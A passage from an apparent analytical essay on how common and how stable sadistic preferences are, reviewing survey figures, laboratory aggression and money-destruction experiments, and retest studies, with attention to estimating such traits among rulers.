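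Results from the longer, 70-statement version also suggest that people admit to vengeful wishes more readily than to cruelty. In *Age and Gender Differences in Socially Aversive (“Dark”) Personality Traits*, Hartung, Bader and colleagues analysed answers from 12,501 visitors to the dark factor website and grouped the statements into five themes. Vindictiveness, the tendency to seek retaliation, had the highest average, at 2.88 out of 5, while sadism averaged 2.32. The comparison isn't perfect, because they define their sadism theme as inflicting harm for personal gain, which could include a mugger who doesn't enjoy hurting people.

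The German figure for revenge, about 12%, is lower than the 16.7% for the hell statement. The gap may mean little, since the samples and scales differ. But the German question is about actions rather than wishes like the one in the hell statement, and many people who would like an enemy to suffer never act on it, because of fear, scruples or lack of opportunity.

Researchers could learn much more by asking respondents whom they had in mind, what that person had done, and whether they would still want him to suffer if he turned out to be innocent. They could also ask again six months later, since someone in the middle of a bitter divorce might answer differently by then. Until someone does this, the 16.7% is best treated as the share of people who say they want a particular person to suffer. Most of them probably have a conditional preference, in the terms used earlier.

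### What careless answers do to the figures

Some people click through a survey without reading it. If they choose among five options at random, two-fifths of them will land on "agree" or "strongly agree". Let *c* be the share of respondents who answer at random and *t* the share of everyone else who agree. Then:

observed agreement = 0.4 × *c* + *t* × (1 − *c*)

If 10% of respondents answered the hell statement at random, they would contribute 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points of the 16.7% who agreed. The other 12.7 points would come from the remaining 90%, so agreement among them would be 12.7 / 0.9, or about 14%. That is somewhat lower than 16.7% but leads to much the same conclusion. Careless answers could account for all of the 16.7% only if about 42% of respondents answered at random, which is hard to believe.

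The same correction has a bigger effect on rarer answers. In the survey, 3.6% strongly disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. If a tenth of respondents answered at random, they would account for 2 of those 3.6 percentage points, since one option in five is "strongly disagree". Dividing the remaining 1.6 points by the 0.9 of respondents who were attentive gives about 1.8%, half the original figure. The 6.4% who strongly agreed with the hell statement would fall to 4.9%.

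If 2.5% of respondents answer at random, they produce 0.4 × 2.5% = 1% agreement with any statement. So if a survey found that 1% of people agreed they would enjoy torturing a stranger, that would be very weak evidence that anyone who would enjoy it had taken part, unless the researchers had removed nearly all the careless answers. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to a million wouldn't help, because the number of careless answers would grow in proportion.

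The correction for inattention depends on how careless people answer, which isn't purely random. If 10% of respondents had chosen the middle option every time, agreement with the hell statement among everyone else would be 16.7 / 0.9, or 18.6%, so careless answers would have lowered the measured figure. If 5% had chosen "strongly agree" as a joke, agreement among everyone else would be (16.7 − 5) / 0.95, or 12.3%. Many people who wish to hurt others probably conceal it, which would make the true figure higher.

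With any of these corrections, the share of people who agree with the hell statement stays between roughly 12% and 19%. For common answers like this one, the meaning of the question is a bigger source of doubt than careless clicking.

### What a representative sample looks like

Međedović and Hromatko (2025), in *Adaptiveness of dark personalities*, used a sample much closer to a national population than student samples or website visitors are. It consisted of 690 Croatians aged 21 to 66, with an average age of nearly 48. Half were women, and more than a third lived in places with 2,000 residents or fewer. The polling company Ipsos surveyed them online in March 2025 with the SD4.

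Međedović and Hromatko call the sample probabilistic, which would mean that everyone in the population had a known chance of being selected. But Ipsos drew it from people who had already joined its online panel, and used quotas to balance age and education. The sample therefore matches the country on age and education but leaves out everyone who would never join a survey panel.

The average sadism score was 1.73 out of 5, between "strongly disagree" and "disagree", with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 0.62. This was the lowest average of the four dark traits. Psychopathy averaged 1.85, narcissism 2.55 and Machiavellianism 3.16, slightly above the middle of the scale. Many respondents admitted to a calculating attitude to other people but rejected the sadism statements, so they were not simply denying everything unflattering.

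The average and standard deviation also allow a rough estimate of how many people scored high. The midpoint of the scale is (3 − 1.73) / 0.62, or about two, standard deviations above the average. If scores followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about 2% of people would score above the midpoint. But nobody can score below 1, so the scores must bunch up at the bottom and trail off towards the top. Under a curve of that shape with the same average and spread (a gamma distribution starting at 1), about 5% of people would score above the midpoint and slightly under 1% above 4, the level of someone who on average agrees with the statements.

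These figures are estimates from an assumed curve, not counts. Some of the people above the midpoint may not want anyone to suffer, since three of the SD4's seven sadism statements are about watching violence. The sample still shows how far a typical adult is from endorsing sadism, and how misleading student samples can be. The 160 students in the first startle study averaged 2.39 on the same scale, more than one Croatian standard deviation above the Croatian average. Age probably explains much of that gap, and language and culture may explain some of it.

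### Sex and age

Men report more sadism than women. Among the website visitors that Hartung and colleagues studied, men averaged 2.45 on the sadism theme and women 2.18, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Men also scored higher on vindictiveness, at 3.05 against 2.70. As far as Hartung and colleagues could tell, the questionnaire measured the same thing in the same way for both sexes, so the sadism gap is easier to trust than the one on the ASP, whose statements may work differently for men and women.

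A modest difference between men's and women's average scores can mean a large difference in how many of each score very high. If the scores of each sex followed a normal curve, about 0.6% of women and 2.5% of men would average 4 or more on the sadism theme, so men would be about four times as likely as women to score that high. Most men would still score low, and the two groups' scores would overlap heavily.

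Younger adults score higher than older ones. Hartung and colleagues found that dark factor scores were about 0.2 standard deviations lower for each additional decade of age, and sadism followed much the same pattern. If the students in the startle study were about 20, they were nearly three decades younger than the average Croatian respondent, and age alone could explain about half of the difference between the two samples.

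People with above-average scores on the Spitefulness Scale were also more likely to be male and to be young, according to Oakland University's *Research explores spitefulness, an understudied 'dark' personality trait* (2014).

Hartung and colleagues compared people of different ages at one time, so their results can't show that individuals become kinder with age. People born in different decades may differ. Older people also tend to present themselves more favourably in surveys, which would exaggerate the decline. But many of the older visitors gave the lowest possible answers, so the scale couldn't measure any further differences among them, which would understate the decline.

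The prevalence of sadistic preferences among students can't be assumed to hold for all adults. A sample of male students would probably give too high a figure. A sample of mostly female students, which is typical in psychology research, could give a figure that is too high or too low.

### A range for each definition

The evidence doesn't support a single percentage, because the definitions cover different people. In the table below, the lower figures for the three dark factor statements count only the strongest answers and are corrected on the assumption that 10% of respondents answered at random. The upper figures count all agreement, without correction. The lower figure for revenge is corrected the same way, with three of the seven options counting as agreement.

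| Definition | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting particular people to suffer | 5% to 17% | Hell statement |
| Taking revenge for a serious wrong | 9% to 12% | German Socio-Economic Panel |
| Accepting harm to oneself to harm someone disliked (spite) | 6% to 21% | Punch statement |
| Not being very uncomfortable about hurting people (callousness) | 2% to 12% | Discomfort statement |
| Sexual gratification from inflicting pain, usually with consent | 2% to 6% | Older studies and the survey of 1,040 adults |
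| Everyday sadism | Under 1% to 7% | Croatian sample and Irish students |

These ranges don't allow for concealment, which could raise any of them.

None of the surveys isolates unconditional sadism, the wish for people to suffer whoever they are and whatever they have done. People with that wish are probably a small part of those who count as everyday sadists, so 7% is a generous upper limit, and the true figure could be far below 1%. Careless answers prevent ordinary surveys from measuring anything that rare.

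The choice of definition matters a lot when many people hold power in turn. The chance that at least one of ten randomly picked rulers has a given preference is nearly 10% if 1% of adults have it, as in the earlier illustration, 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if 5% do, and 84% if 17% do. If rulers were no worse than other people, ten in a row would probably include someone who wanted particular people to suffer, but might well include no one who wanted suffering for its own sake. A test that excluded everyone with the more common preference would disqualify up to one adult in six.

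The surveys leave out many of the people who matter most. Lobbestael and colleagues point out that most research on sadism and personality uses young, highly educated people from similar cultures. Online panels leave out people without internet access, most prisoners and people who never answer surveys. The Croatian sample includes nobody over 66, but many rulers are older than that.

Most countries also have little or no data on sadism, and figures from rich democracies could be too low for countries with the harshest conditions. *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of more than 1.7 million people in 183 countries. Dark factor scores were modestly higher in societies with more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence. The study measured the dark factor as a whole, so sadism may not follow the same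 pattern.

No survey here samples people with great political power. Few such people would answer honestly if one did, because someone hoping to govern a country has a strong incentive to deny having sadistic preferences.

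## Laboratory tests of harming others for pleasure

Laboratory experiments avoid one weakness of questionnaires by recording what people do when they have a chance to harm others. Researchers can't let participants badly hurt anyone, so the harm is either fake or small, such as a loud noise or the loss of a few euros.

### Killing bugs

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) told psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs. Each student had to choose one of four tasks: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs, in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to put the bugs in the grinder and push its lid down to crush them. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from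 the blades, but the machine still made a realistic crunching sound.

Of the 71 students with usable data, 19 (26.8%) chose to kill bugs, 19 chose to help kill them, 24 chose to clean toilets and nine chose the ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs had the highest average score on the SSIS. After the researchers accounted for the other dark traits, gender and fear of bugs, each extra point on the SSIS multiplied the odds of a more sadistic choice by 3.41 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 10.76).

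Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a student has a 27% chance of choosing to kill, which is odds of 0.37. A student one standard deviation higher in sadism would have odds 2.10 times as high, or a 44% chance. The same calculation for the two ends of the confidence interval gives 28% and 61%. The data are therefore compatible with this difference in sadism barely changing the chance of choosing to kill, or more than doubling it.

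The result also depends on the controls. Without controls for gender and fear of bugs, the odds ratio was 2.39, with an interval from 0.82 to 6.90, which includes 1, the value for no association. Controlling for fear of bugs is reasonable, since a cruel person who is terrified of bugs might choose to clean toilets instead, but a finding that needs particular controls to reach statistical significance is fragile. A high tolerance for disgusting things doesn't seem to explain the association, because sadism scores were unrelated to how easily the students felt disgust.

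The 26.8% is weak evidence of how common sadism is, because students who picked a task at random would have chosen killing 25% of the time. Buckels and colleagues deliberately offered no pleasant or neutral task, because most people would have taken it, so some students may have killed bugs only to avoid enduring pain or cleaning other people's toilets. *People with a preference for staying up late show higher tendencies* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later experiment in China in which 214 adults could decline. Only 25 of them (12%) put a bug in the grinder. The British Psychological Society reports an experiment with maggots in which 13 of 129 people (10%) used the grinder, nearly all of them while watching a deliberately boring film. Even 12% probably overestimates sadism, since people may grind a bug out of curiosity or because they doubt that it can suffer.

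Buckels and colleagues also asked the students afterwards how happy, excited and aroused they felt. Among students with high sadism scores, those who had killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who had not. Students with low scores showed no such difference. But the researchers didn't measure pleasure beforehand, and the students who chose toilets or ice water never had to do those tasks, so there is no very good comparison for the pleasure of those who killed bugs.

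### Blasting a harmless opponent

In the second experiment, another 71 students played a computer game against an opponent, supposedly a student of the same sex in another room. Whoever pressed a button faster won the round and could blast the loser with noise. The players chose a volume from 0 to 10 (90 decibels) before each round, and the winner could hold the blast for up to five seconds. The opponent was fictitious, and its volume was always 0, so students who used the noise believed they were hurting someone who had done nothing to them.

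Blasting took no effort for 32 of the students. Among them, the strength of the blasts correlated at 0.57 with direct sadism, measured by seven statements from the VAST, and at 0.62 with psychopathy. Narcissism also predicted stronger blasts (0.39). Students with higher sadism scores turned up the volume after the first round, when they had learned that the opponent wouldn't retaliate.

The other 39 students had to earn each blast by counting how often a letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense text. Those with higher sadism scores did this more often (a correlation of 0.40). None of the other dark traits had a statistically significant correlation with working for blasts, and Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists will work for the chance to hurt an innocent person.

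That conclusion is stronger than the data. When the researchers entered all four dark traits and gender together, the result for sadism missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.08). The reported degrees of freedom imply that this analysis covered only 27 of the 39 students. With 27 people, the correlation of 0.40 for sadism has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.68, and the correlation of 0.22 for psychopathy has one from about −0.18 to 0.56. These intervals overlap too much to show that sadism matters more than psychopathy, which one would need to know to treat them as separate traits.

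Samples this small can show that some students will go to some trouble to hurt a harmless stranger for no reward, but they don't reliably show how strongly a questionnaire score predicts this. Small studies that reach statistical significance also tend to overestimate the effect, because a smaller estimate wouldn't have been significant.

### Pleasure that depends on the victim's pain

*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) provides much better evidence, from eight studies with 2,255 people in total. Some participants chose how loud a noise to play into another person's headphones and for how long. Others chose how much hot sauce to give someone who hated spicy food. People with higher sadism scores did more harm, even after controlling for general aggressiveness, impulsivity and other dark traits. They also reported more pleasure while doing it, and this pleasure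 accounted for much of the link between their scores and their aggression.

Chester also reports, in his account of the studies for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), that sadistic participants were often just as aggressive towards innocent people as towards people who had insulted or rejected them. This is some of the best evidence that sadism questionnaires partly measure an unconditional wish to hurt people, because someone who wants to hurt people only when wronged should be less aggressive towards a stranger who has done nothing.

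One of the eight studies tested whether the pleasure came from the suffering itself. The researchers told half of the participants that their noise blasts had given the other person a painful migraine, and the other half that the blasts had only been a little annoying. More sadistic participants enjoyed the aggression more than others did if they thought they had caused a migraine, but less than others did if they thought they had done no real harm. Callousness alone wouldn't explain their disappointment at doing no harm. Enjoying power over people might, since blasts that achieve nothing are poor evidence of power, so the study doesn't settle whether sadists want pain or control.

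People may also report pleasure at a wrongdoer's pain to show that they are on the side of justice. *Non-Sadistic Pleasure from Pain?* describes a test of this with 604 people, who read about painful things happening to someone who had behaved badly. The researchers led some to believe that moral people enjoy such pain more than others do, and led the rest to believe that moral people find it more upsetting. People with higher sadism scores reported more pleasure in both groups, so they don't seem to have been trying to look moral. The experiment doesn't show how they would have felt about an innocent victim.

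People without high sadism scores can also take pleasure in hurting others. In *Do People Hurt Others Because It Feels Good?*, from the International Society for Research on Aggression (ISRA), Chester describes an imaging study in which people retaliated against someone who had repeatedly provoked them. Their aggression was associated with activity in the brain's reward circuitry, and those who inhibited this activity more were less aggressive. As with other brain scans, the activity doesn't prove enjoyment. But if revenge does feel good to most people, a laboratory test that includes any provocation will pick up many people who enjoy revenge but aren't sadistic.

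### Mood afterwards

The pleasure doesn't seem to last. In Chester and colleagues' studies, people with higher sadism scores felt sadder and angrier after the aggression. Chester compares this to a hangover and suggests that sadists might look for another victim to feel better, much as a heavy drinker has another drink. This is a guess, and feeling bad afterwards could just as well discourage someone from doing it again. The difference matters because a person with many potential victims and no restraints could repeat the experience as often as they liked.

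Violent video games seem to have a different effect. In an experiment reported in *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, people with higher sadism scores were in a less negative mood than others after playing a violent game, but scores had no significant association with negative mood after a nonviolent one. Sadism was associated with a more positive mood after both games, and violence made little difference to this association. Perhaps players feel no worse afterwards because nobody is hurt, though the two sets of studies differ in other ways too.

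### When scores and behaviour disagree

Sadism questionnaire scores, cruel acts and enjoyment of those acts don't always go together. In *Those who (enjoy to) hurt*, Lobbestael, Wolf and colleagues (2024) gave 120 people in Maastricht a bug task and a noise task, in random order. Unlike Buckels and colleagues, they asked about pleasure before and after each task. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, 11% of participants reported more pleasure after grinding bugs than before, and 20% did after blasting another person with noise (actually an actor in a recorded video). Some may have been glad to finish, so even these low figures could overstate how many enjoyed causing harm.

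Coldheartedness, a part of psychopathy that involves a lack of emotional concern for others, was the trait that best predicted enjoyment of bug grinding. Coldhearted people also scored higher on sadism questionnaires, but they didn't grind more bugs than anyone else. Psychopathy as a whole weakly predicted noise blasting. More narcissistic people blasted less, whereas in the 2013 experiment they had blasted more when it took no effort.

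These mismatches don't show that the questionnaires are worthless, because a single act is an unreliable measure of a lasting trait. How many bugs someone grinds on one afternoon depends on squeamishness, on what they think the experimenter wants, and on whether they believe the story about the grinder. Killing bugs can also change how a person feels about it. Lobbestael and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told to grind five bugs at the start had a more favourable change in mood than people told to grind one.

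Sadism scores may also predict willingness to hurt people better than they predict enjoyment of it. Siamro and Jordan had people read short accounts of someone causing emotional harm. CAST scores correlated at 0.37 with willingness to do something similar and at 0.13 with positive feelings about the account. For accounts of more general harm, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.22. Reading about harm is a weak substitute for doing it, so the low correlations with pleasure may partly reflect the method. Still, someone with a high score could be more willing than most people to hurt others, yet get little pleasure from it.

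### Paying to destroy other people's money

Economists test a related preference by letting people destroy each other's money. The destroyer never receives the money, so a purely selfish player has no reason to destroy it, especially if they have to pay to do so.

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) had 116 people play in groups of four. The players first won money by betting, and two players in each group also got an arbitrary bonus, which left them with about £11 on average, compared with about £6 for the others. Everyone could then anonymously "burn" other players' money by paying 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session.

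Although they had to pay to do it, 62.5% of players burned other players' money, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings this way. The price made little difference until it reached 25 pence. Some players may have misunderstood the rules, but even when the researchers gave extra explanations and excluded people who still seemed confused, 58% burned money.

Most players burned the richest person's money at least as much as anyone else's. Players without a bonus also considered whether someone had won their money by betting or received it as an undeserved gift. This looks like envy or a sense of unfairness, and it doesn't require wanting people to suffer. In a later version, from Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye*, only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect, so a player whose choice counted couldn't have their own money burned by anyone else. Almost half the players still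 burned money, and three in four again targeted the richer players more.

Abbink and Sadrieh designed the "joy-of-destruction game" for *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008). Both players expect to earn the same amount, which is meant to remove envy as a motive. Forty Dutch students earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost to themselves. In the open version, each player could see exactly how much the other had destroyed. In the hidden version, each player also lost a randomly drawn amount, so players usually couldn't tell how much of their loss was deliberate.

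Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. The same pairs played for eight or ten rounds, so these percentages are not the share of students who destroyed money. Students who had earned less didn't destroy significantly more, which counts against envy as the motive.

Later researchers have mostly used a single round, so that nobody can retaliate. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews this research. In one experiment, by Abbink and Herrmann, participants could pay one unit to destroy five units of someone else's money. About a quarter did so when they could hide it, and a tenth when they couldn't.

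| Experiment | Cost of destroying one unit | Rate of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and Oswald, unequal earnings | 0.02 to 0.25 | 62.5% of people |
| Zizzo, one player's choice counts | Varied | Almost 50% of people |
| Abbink and Sadrieh, hidden | None | 39.4% of decisions |
| Abbink and Sadrieh, open | None | 8.5% of decisions |
| Abbink and Herrmann, hidden | 0.2 | 25.8% of people |
| Abbink and Herrmann, open | 0.2 | 10% of people |

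A 2025 meta-analysis by Karakostas and colleagues, which Jeon and Mago cite, found that people destroy others' money about 30% of the time when they can. That average covers people with very different motives, so it doesn't show that 30% of people are sadists.

### Fear, boredom and malice

Fear is probably the most important of these other motives. Of the people who destroyed money in Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56% expected their partner to do the same to them. Counting only the destroyers who did not expect this lowers the rate from 25.8% to about 11% (25.8 × 0.437). This is only a rough measure of malice, since someone can expect an attack and also enjoy attacking.

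A cleaner test lets only one of the two players destroy anything, because that player has nothing to fear. The results reviewed by Jeon and Mago vary. In a game by Abbink and de Haan, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. The rate of destruction was 78% when both players could do this and zero when only one could. Simunovic and colleagues found that the rate fell from about half to 4%, and when they let people defend themselves instead, most of those who had chosen to strike first chose defence. But Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5% of people destroyed money even though they were safe, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that about 11% of American participants did so when it was free and they knew nothing about the other person.

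When neither fear nor envy motivates them, between none and about 15% of people destroy a stranger's money. Some of these people may be bored. Müller and colleagues found significantly less destruction when participants had something else to do at the same time. Others may like having an effect on what happens, whether good or bad. In an experiment in Namibia by Prediger and colleagues, 16% of the people who destroyed someone's income also gave more than the median amount to a common fund in another game.

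Players in these games don't see the victim or learn how they feel, and losing a euro or two is hardly suffering. The games therefore measure spite in Buhler's sense, the wish to frustrate what others want, better than they measure sadism. They also provide little evidence on whether the people who destroy money are the ones with high sadism scores. Jeon and Mago call the evidence on personality "decidedly mixed", and most of it concerns broad traits such as extraversion, or dark traits other than sadism.

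*The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences* (Hilbig, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) compared sadism scores with choices about money in a German study of 2,707 adults. Each participant made six choices about how many points to give themselves and an anonymous stranger, with ten points worth €0.20. In one choice, the options ranged from 85 points for oneself and 15 for the stranger to 100 for oneself and 50 for the stranger. A person who took the first option gave up 15 points, or 30 cents, to stop the stranger from getting another 35 points.

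The researchers summarised each person's choices as an angle:

angle = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

Someone who gives the stranger as much as they keep has an angle of 45°. Someone who always tries to be as far ahead of the stranger as possible keeps 90 points on average and gives 38.3, which makes the angle about −16°. A negative angle means the person treats the stranger's gain as a loss.

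Participants had completed a questionnaire on the dark factor, D, about 110 days earlier on average. Hilbig and colleagues found that none of 58 other traits and beliefs, including sadism, meaningfully improved the prediction of people's choices beyond D. This is good evidence that a sadism score adds nothing useful to D for predicting how someone divides money.

The German task is weaker evidence that sadism adds nothing to D when the harm is painful. Even a person with a strongly negative angle in that task may only want to come out ahead, and someone who enjoys seeing people in pain may not care whether a stranger they never meet gets another 70 cents. Chester and colleagues found that sadism predicted harming others with noise blasts and hot sauce even after controlling for other dark traits, although they did not control for D itself.

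## How stable sadism is over years

A laboratory test measures people only once, but some rulers stay in power for decades. A student who blasts a harmless stranger with noise today may not want to do so in five years. Researchers study how long a preference lasts by giving the same people the same questionnaire again months or years later.

### Two kinds of stability

Rank-order stability is how well people keep their position relative to one another, expressed as a correlation between earlier and later scores. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019), a study of personality across 50 years, describes these as the two most widely used approaches.

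A group's average sadism and the ranking of its members can give opposite impressions of how stable sadism is. If everyone in a class loses half a point of sadism between the ages of 20 and 30, the average falls, but the cruellest student at 20 is still the cruellest at 30, and the correlation between scores at the two ages is 1. If half of the class becomes crueller and the other half becomes kinder by the same amount, the average stays the same, but the ranking can change a lot.

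People's scores can also change when their personalities haven't, because they misread a statement, hesitate between "disagree" and "neutral", or answer after a bad day at work. Retesting people after a few weeks gives a rough estimate of this measurement error, since few people's personalities change much in a month. When Moshagen and colleagues gave 77 people the dark factor questionnaire twice, about 34 days apart, the scores correlated at 0.95 for the 70-statement version and 0.90 for the 16-statement version. Malesza, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2017) tested a German version of the Short Dark Triad, which has about nine statements each for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and found four-week correlations of 0.73 or higher. Errors cancel out less when a scale has fewer statements. Most sadism scales are about as short as those in the Short Dark Triad, so their scores may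 contain similar measurement error.

Measurement error and real change both lower the correlation between scores taken years apart. The correction for the overlap between sadism and psychopathy works here too. Because both scores come from the same questionnaire, the correlation is divided by that questionnaire's reliability, so an observed 0.7 with a reliability of 0.8 becomes 0.875. Orth, Krauss and Back, in *Development of Narcissism Across the Life Span*, applied such a correction to retest correlations in a meta-analysis of 51 samples with 37,247 people. The result depends on how reliability is measured. Cronbach's alpha compares answers given on the same day, so a correction based on it counts the effect of a bad mood that day as real change.

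### How many people stay in the top 2%

The people with the most extreme scores matter most here, and their scores are also the most likely to fall. Suppose scores follow a normal curve on both occasions. The top 2% are then those at least 2.05 standard deviations above the average. The share of them who are still in the top 2% later is the chance of scoring that high both times, divided by the chance of doing so the first time:

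share still there = P(both scores above 2.05) / 0.02

If the retest correlation is 0.7, about 0.63% of people would score in the top 2% for sadism both times, which is 31% of those who scored that high the first time. If the correlation is 0.9, about 1.16% would, which is 58% of those who scored that high the first time.

| Retest correlation | Share of the top 2% still there | Their average later score, including those who left |
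|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | Average |
| 0.53 | 19% | 1.3 standard deviations above average |
| 0.7 | 31% | 1.7 above |
| 0.9 | 58% | 2.2 above |
| 0.95 | 70% | 2.3 above |

These figures make people look more changeable than they are. With a retest correlation of 0.73 after four weeks, the lowest that Malesza and colleagues found, only about 34% of the people in the top 2% would still be there at the retest. Many of the others were never quite that extreme and scored unusually high the first time by chance, since it is implausible that two-thirds of the most extreme people would reform within a month.

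Correcting for reliability gives a rough estimate of how much turnover is real. If scores correlate at 0.7 over several years and have a reliability of 0.8, people's underlying levels correlate at 0.875, and about 53% of those in the top 2% by underlying level stay there. The other 47% would leave because of real change, compared with the 69% who appear to leave based on scores alone.

Most people who leave the top 2% stay close to it. At a correlation of 0.7, the original top 2% later average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than about 95% of people. The difference between the 98th and 95th percentiles matters little to someone deciding whom to trust with an army. The people who replace those who leave matter more, because a test given once would have missed them. As many people enter the top 2% as leave it, so these newcomers make up 69% of its later members.

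Researchers have to allow for this when they select people with extreme scores. The students in *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* answered the SD4 online, to identify the top and bottom fifths of scorers, and again in person. The researchers used only the in-person scores to predict startle.

These percentages are rough because real sadism scores cluster near the bottom of the scale, but the general pattern doesn't depend on the exact shape of the distribution.

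### The evidence on sadism itself

Zettler, Moshagen and Hilbig ran the longest follow-up with a sadism questionnaire, using members of a German survey panel. In 2014, 1,261 adults aged 18 to 65 answered questionnaires on nine dark traits, including the SSIS. Just under four years later, 470 of them answered again. Moshagen and colleagues describe the rank-order stability of the dark factor, D, over this period as high, and report that changes in individual dark traits could be traced back to changes in D.

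Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality*, reanalysed these data to see how well D in 2014 predicted each trait in 2018. When predicting sadism, they left the sadism statements out of D so that the same statements wouldn't count towards both measures. The correlation was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.61) after correcting for measurement error, so D in 2014 accounted for about 28% of the variation in sadism four years later (0.53² ≈ 0.28).

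The correlation was higher for psychopathy (0.76), Machiavellianism (0.68) and spitefulness (0.66). Sadism may be less stable than these traits, or it may be less closely related to general selfishness. The second explanation fits the models described earlier, in which pleasure in harm is partly separate from antagonism.

The 0.53 is not the retest correlation of sadism, because it compares sadism in 2018 with a different measure in 2014. It still gives some idea of what the retest correlation might be. Suppose that D in 2014 was related to later sadism only because it was related to sadism at the time. Then:

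0.53 = (correlation of D with sadism in 2014) × (four-year stability of sadism)

If D and sadism correlated at 0.75 in 2014, the stability of sadism would be 0.53 / 0.75, or about 0.71. It would have to be at least 0.53, since that correlation can't be more than 1. But Zettler and his colleagues argue that D shapes how the other traits develop, in which case the stability of sadism could be lower. Moshagen and colleagues add that D often predicted later traits about as well as earlier levels of those traits did. If that was true of sadism, its stability would be close to 0.53. A stability between 0.5 and 0.7 seems most likely, which is high enough to show a lasting disposition but low enough for many people to change.

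A shorter follow-up also suggests that sadism is stable, though it is weaker evidence. *Sex Drive among the Dark Tetrad* (Trapnell, Poulter and Paulhus, 2024) found that students with higher sadism scores reported a stronger sex drive and more use of pornography, even when the measures were taken five months apart. The delay applied to 196 of 400 students at the University of Winnipeg, according to *New study links narcissism and sadism to heightened sex drive* (Dolan, 2024). If sadism scores reflected only a passing mood, they shouldn't predict anything five months later. However, men scored higher than women on both sadism and the sexual questions, so the link could persist partly because people's sex stays the same, even if their sadism doesn't.

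Two measurements can't show whether people keep changing. Even three are too few to separate the lasting part of a trait from the passing part, according to Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), an analysis of the German Socio-Economic Panel. Suppose sadism scores correlate at 0.7 over four years. If each person has a fixed level and only passing influences move them away from it, the correlation will still be 0.7 after 20 years. If people instead drift gradually, and the correlation shrinks by the same proportion every four years, it will be 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. After 20 years, about 31% of the original top 2% would still be in the top 2% in the first case, and about 5% in the second.

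In the first three rounds of the German panel, ordinary personality traits showed correlations above 0.9 over one year. Researchers have paid less attention to dark traits. Williams, Martin-Raugh and Lentini (2022), in *Longitudinal Stability and Change of the Dark Triad*, called for more long-term research on these traits in universities, workplaces and the wider community.

### Do people become less sadistic with age?

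Hartung and colleagues report that average scores on the dark factor fell by about a third of a standard deviation over the four years of the German study. If everyone's score fell by that amount, the share of people above the original top-2% threshold would drop from 2% to about 0.85%.

Scores fell by a third of a standard deviation in four years, which is surprisingly fast. Hartung and colleagues found a gap of 0.2 standard deviations per decade between younger and older people, which would imply a fall of only 0.08 over four years. Some of the difference may come from how people answer a questionnaire they have seen before, or from who was willing to answer it twice. German society may also have changed between 2014 and 2018 in ways that affected people of all ages. It would be unwise to assume that scores keep falling this fast.

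A much larger German study provides indirect evidence, since it measured the dark triad but not sadism. *Codevelopment of the dark triad and depressiveness from emerging adulthood to midlife* (Braig, Gonzalez Avilés and Neyer, 2024) followed 5,127 people, aged 22 to 46 at the start, with three surveys over four years. Machiavellianism and psychopathy fell, while narcissism showed no consistent change. The survey statements measuring psychopathy were about callousness, lack of remorse and indifference to morality, so lower scores don't necessarily mean that people had less desire to hurt anyone.

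The changes were also small. On a five-point scale, average Machiavellianism fell from 1.76 to 1.71, while psychopathy fell from 1.76 to 1.70 and then rose to 1.73. Both total changes are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Braig and colleagues report average declines of about 0.3 standard deviations per survey. That is hard to reconcile with these averages unless they used the standard deviation of people's rates of change rather than of their scores. Only 29% of participants took part in all three surveys, but they started with almost the same dark triad scores as the rest, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the result.

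An average can fall even when many people stay the same. Hartung and colleagues describe a study in which average narcissism fell over 23 years, although most participants showed no reliable change. Participants in Braig and colleagues' study also differed in how their psychopathy scores changed.

To predict how power would affect sadism, it helps to know why the average falls with age. One explanation is that people take on jobs and families and learn that nastiness loses them promotions and relationships. If so, someone who faces no such consequences may have little reason to become less nasty, and a person who came to power young might miss most of the usual decline. Another explanation is that testosterone falls with age, which would affect a dictator as much as anyone else. Hartung and colleagues consider both explanations plausible and expect that several causes work together.

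There is less reason to expect mellowing in old age, when many rulers hold office. Waikel measured psychopathic traits in older adults in St. Louis four times over about ten years and found that the traits remained stable (*Validity, Stability, and Change in Psychopathic Traits in Older Adults*). Hartung and colleagues raise the possibility that the decline could reverse late in life, because poor health makes the future less predictable and other people become more tolerant of selfishness.

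### The society people live in

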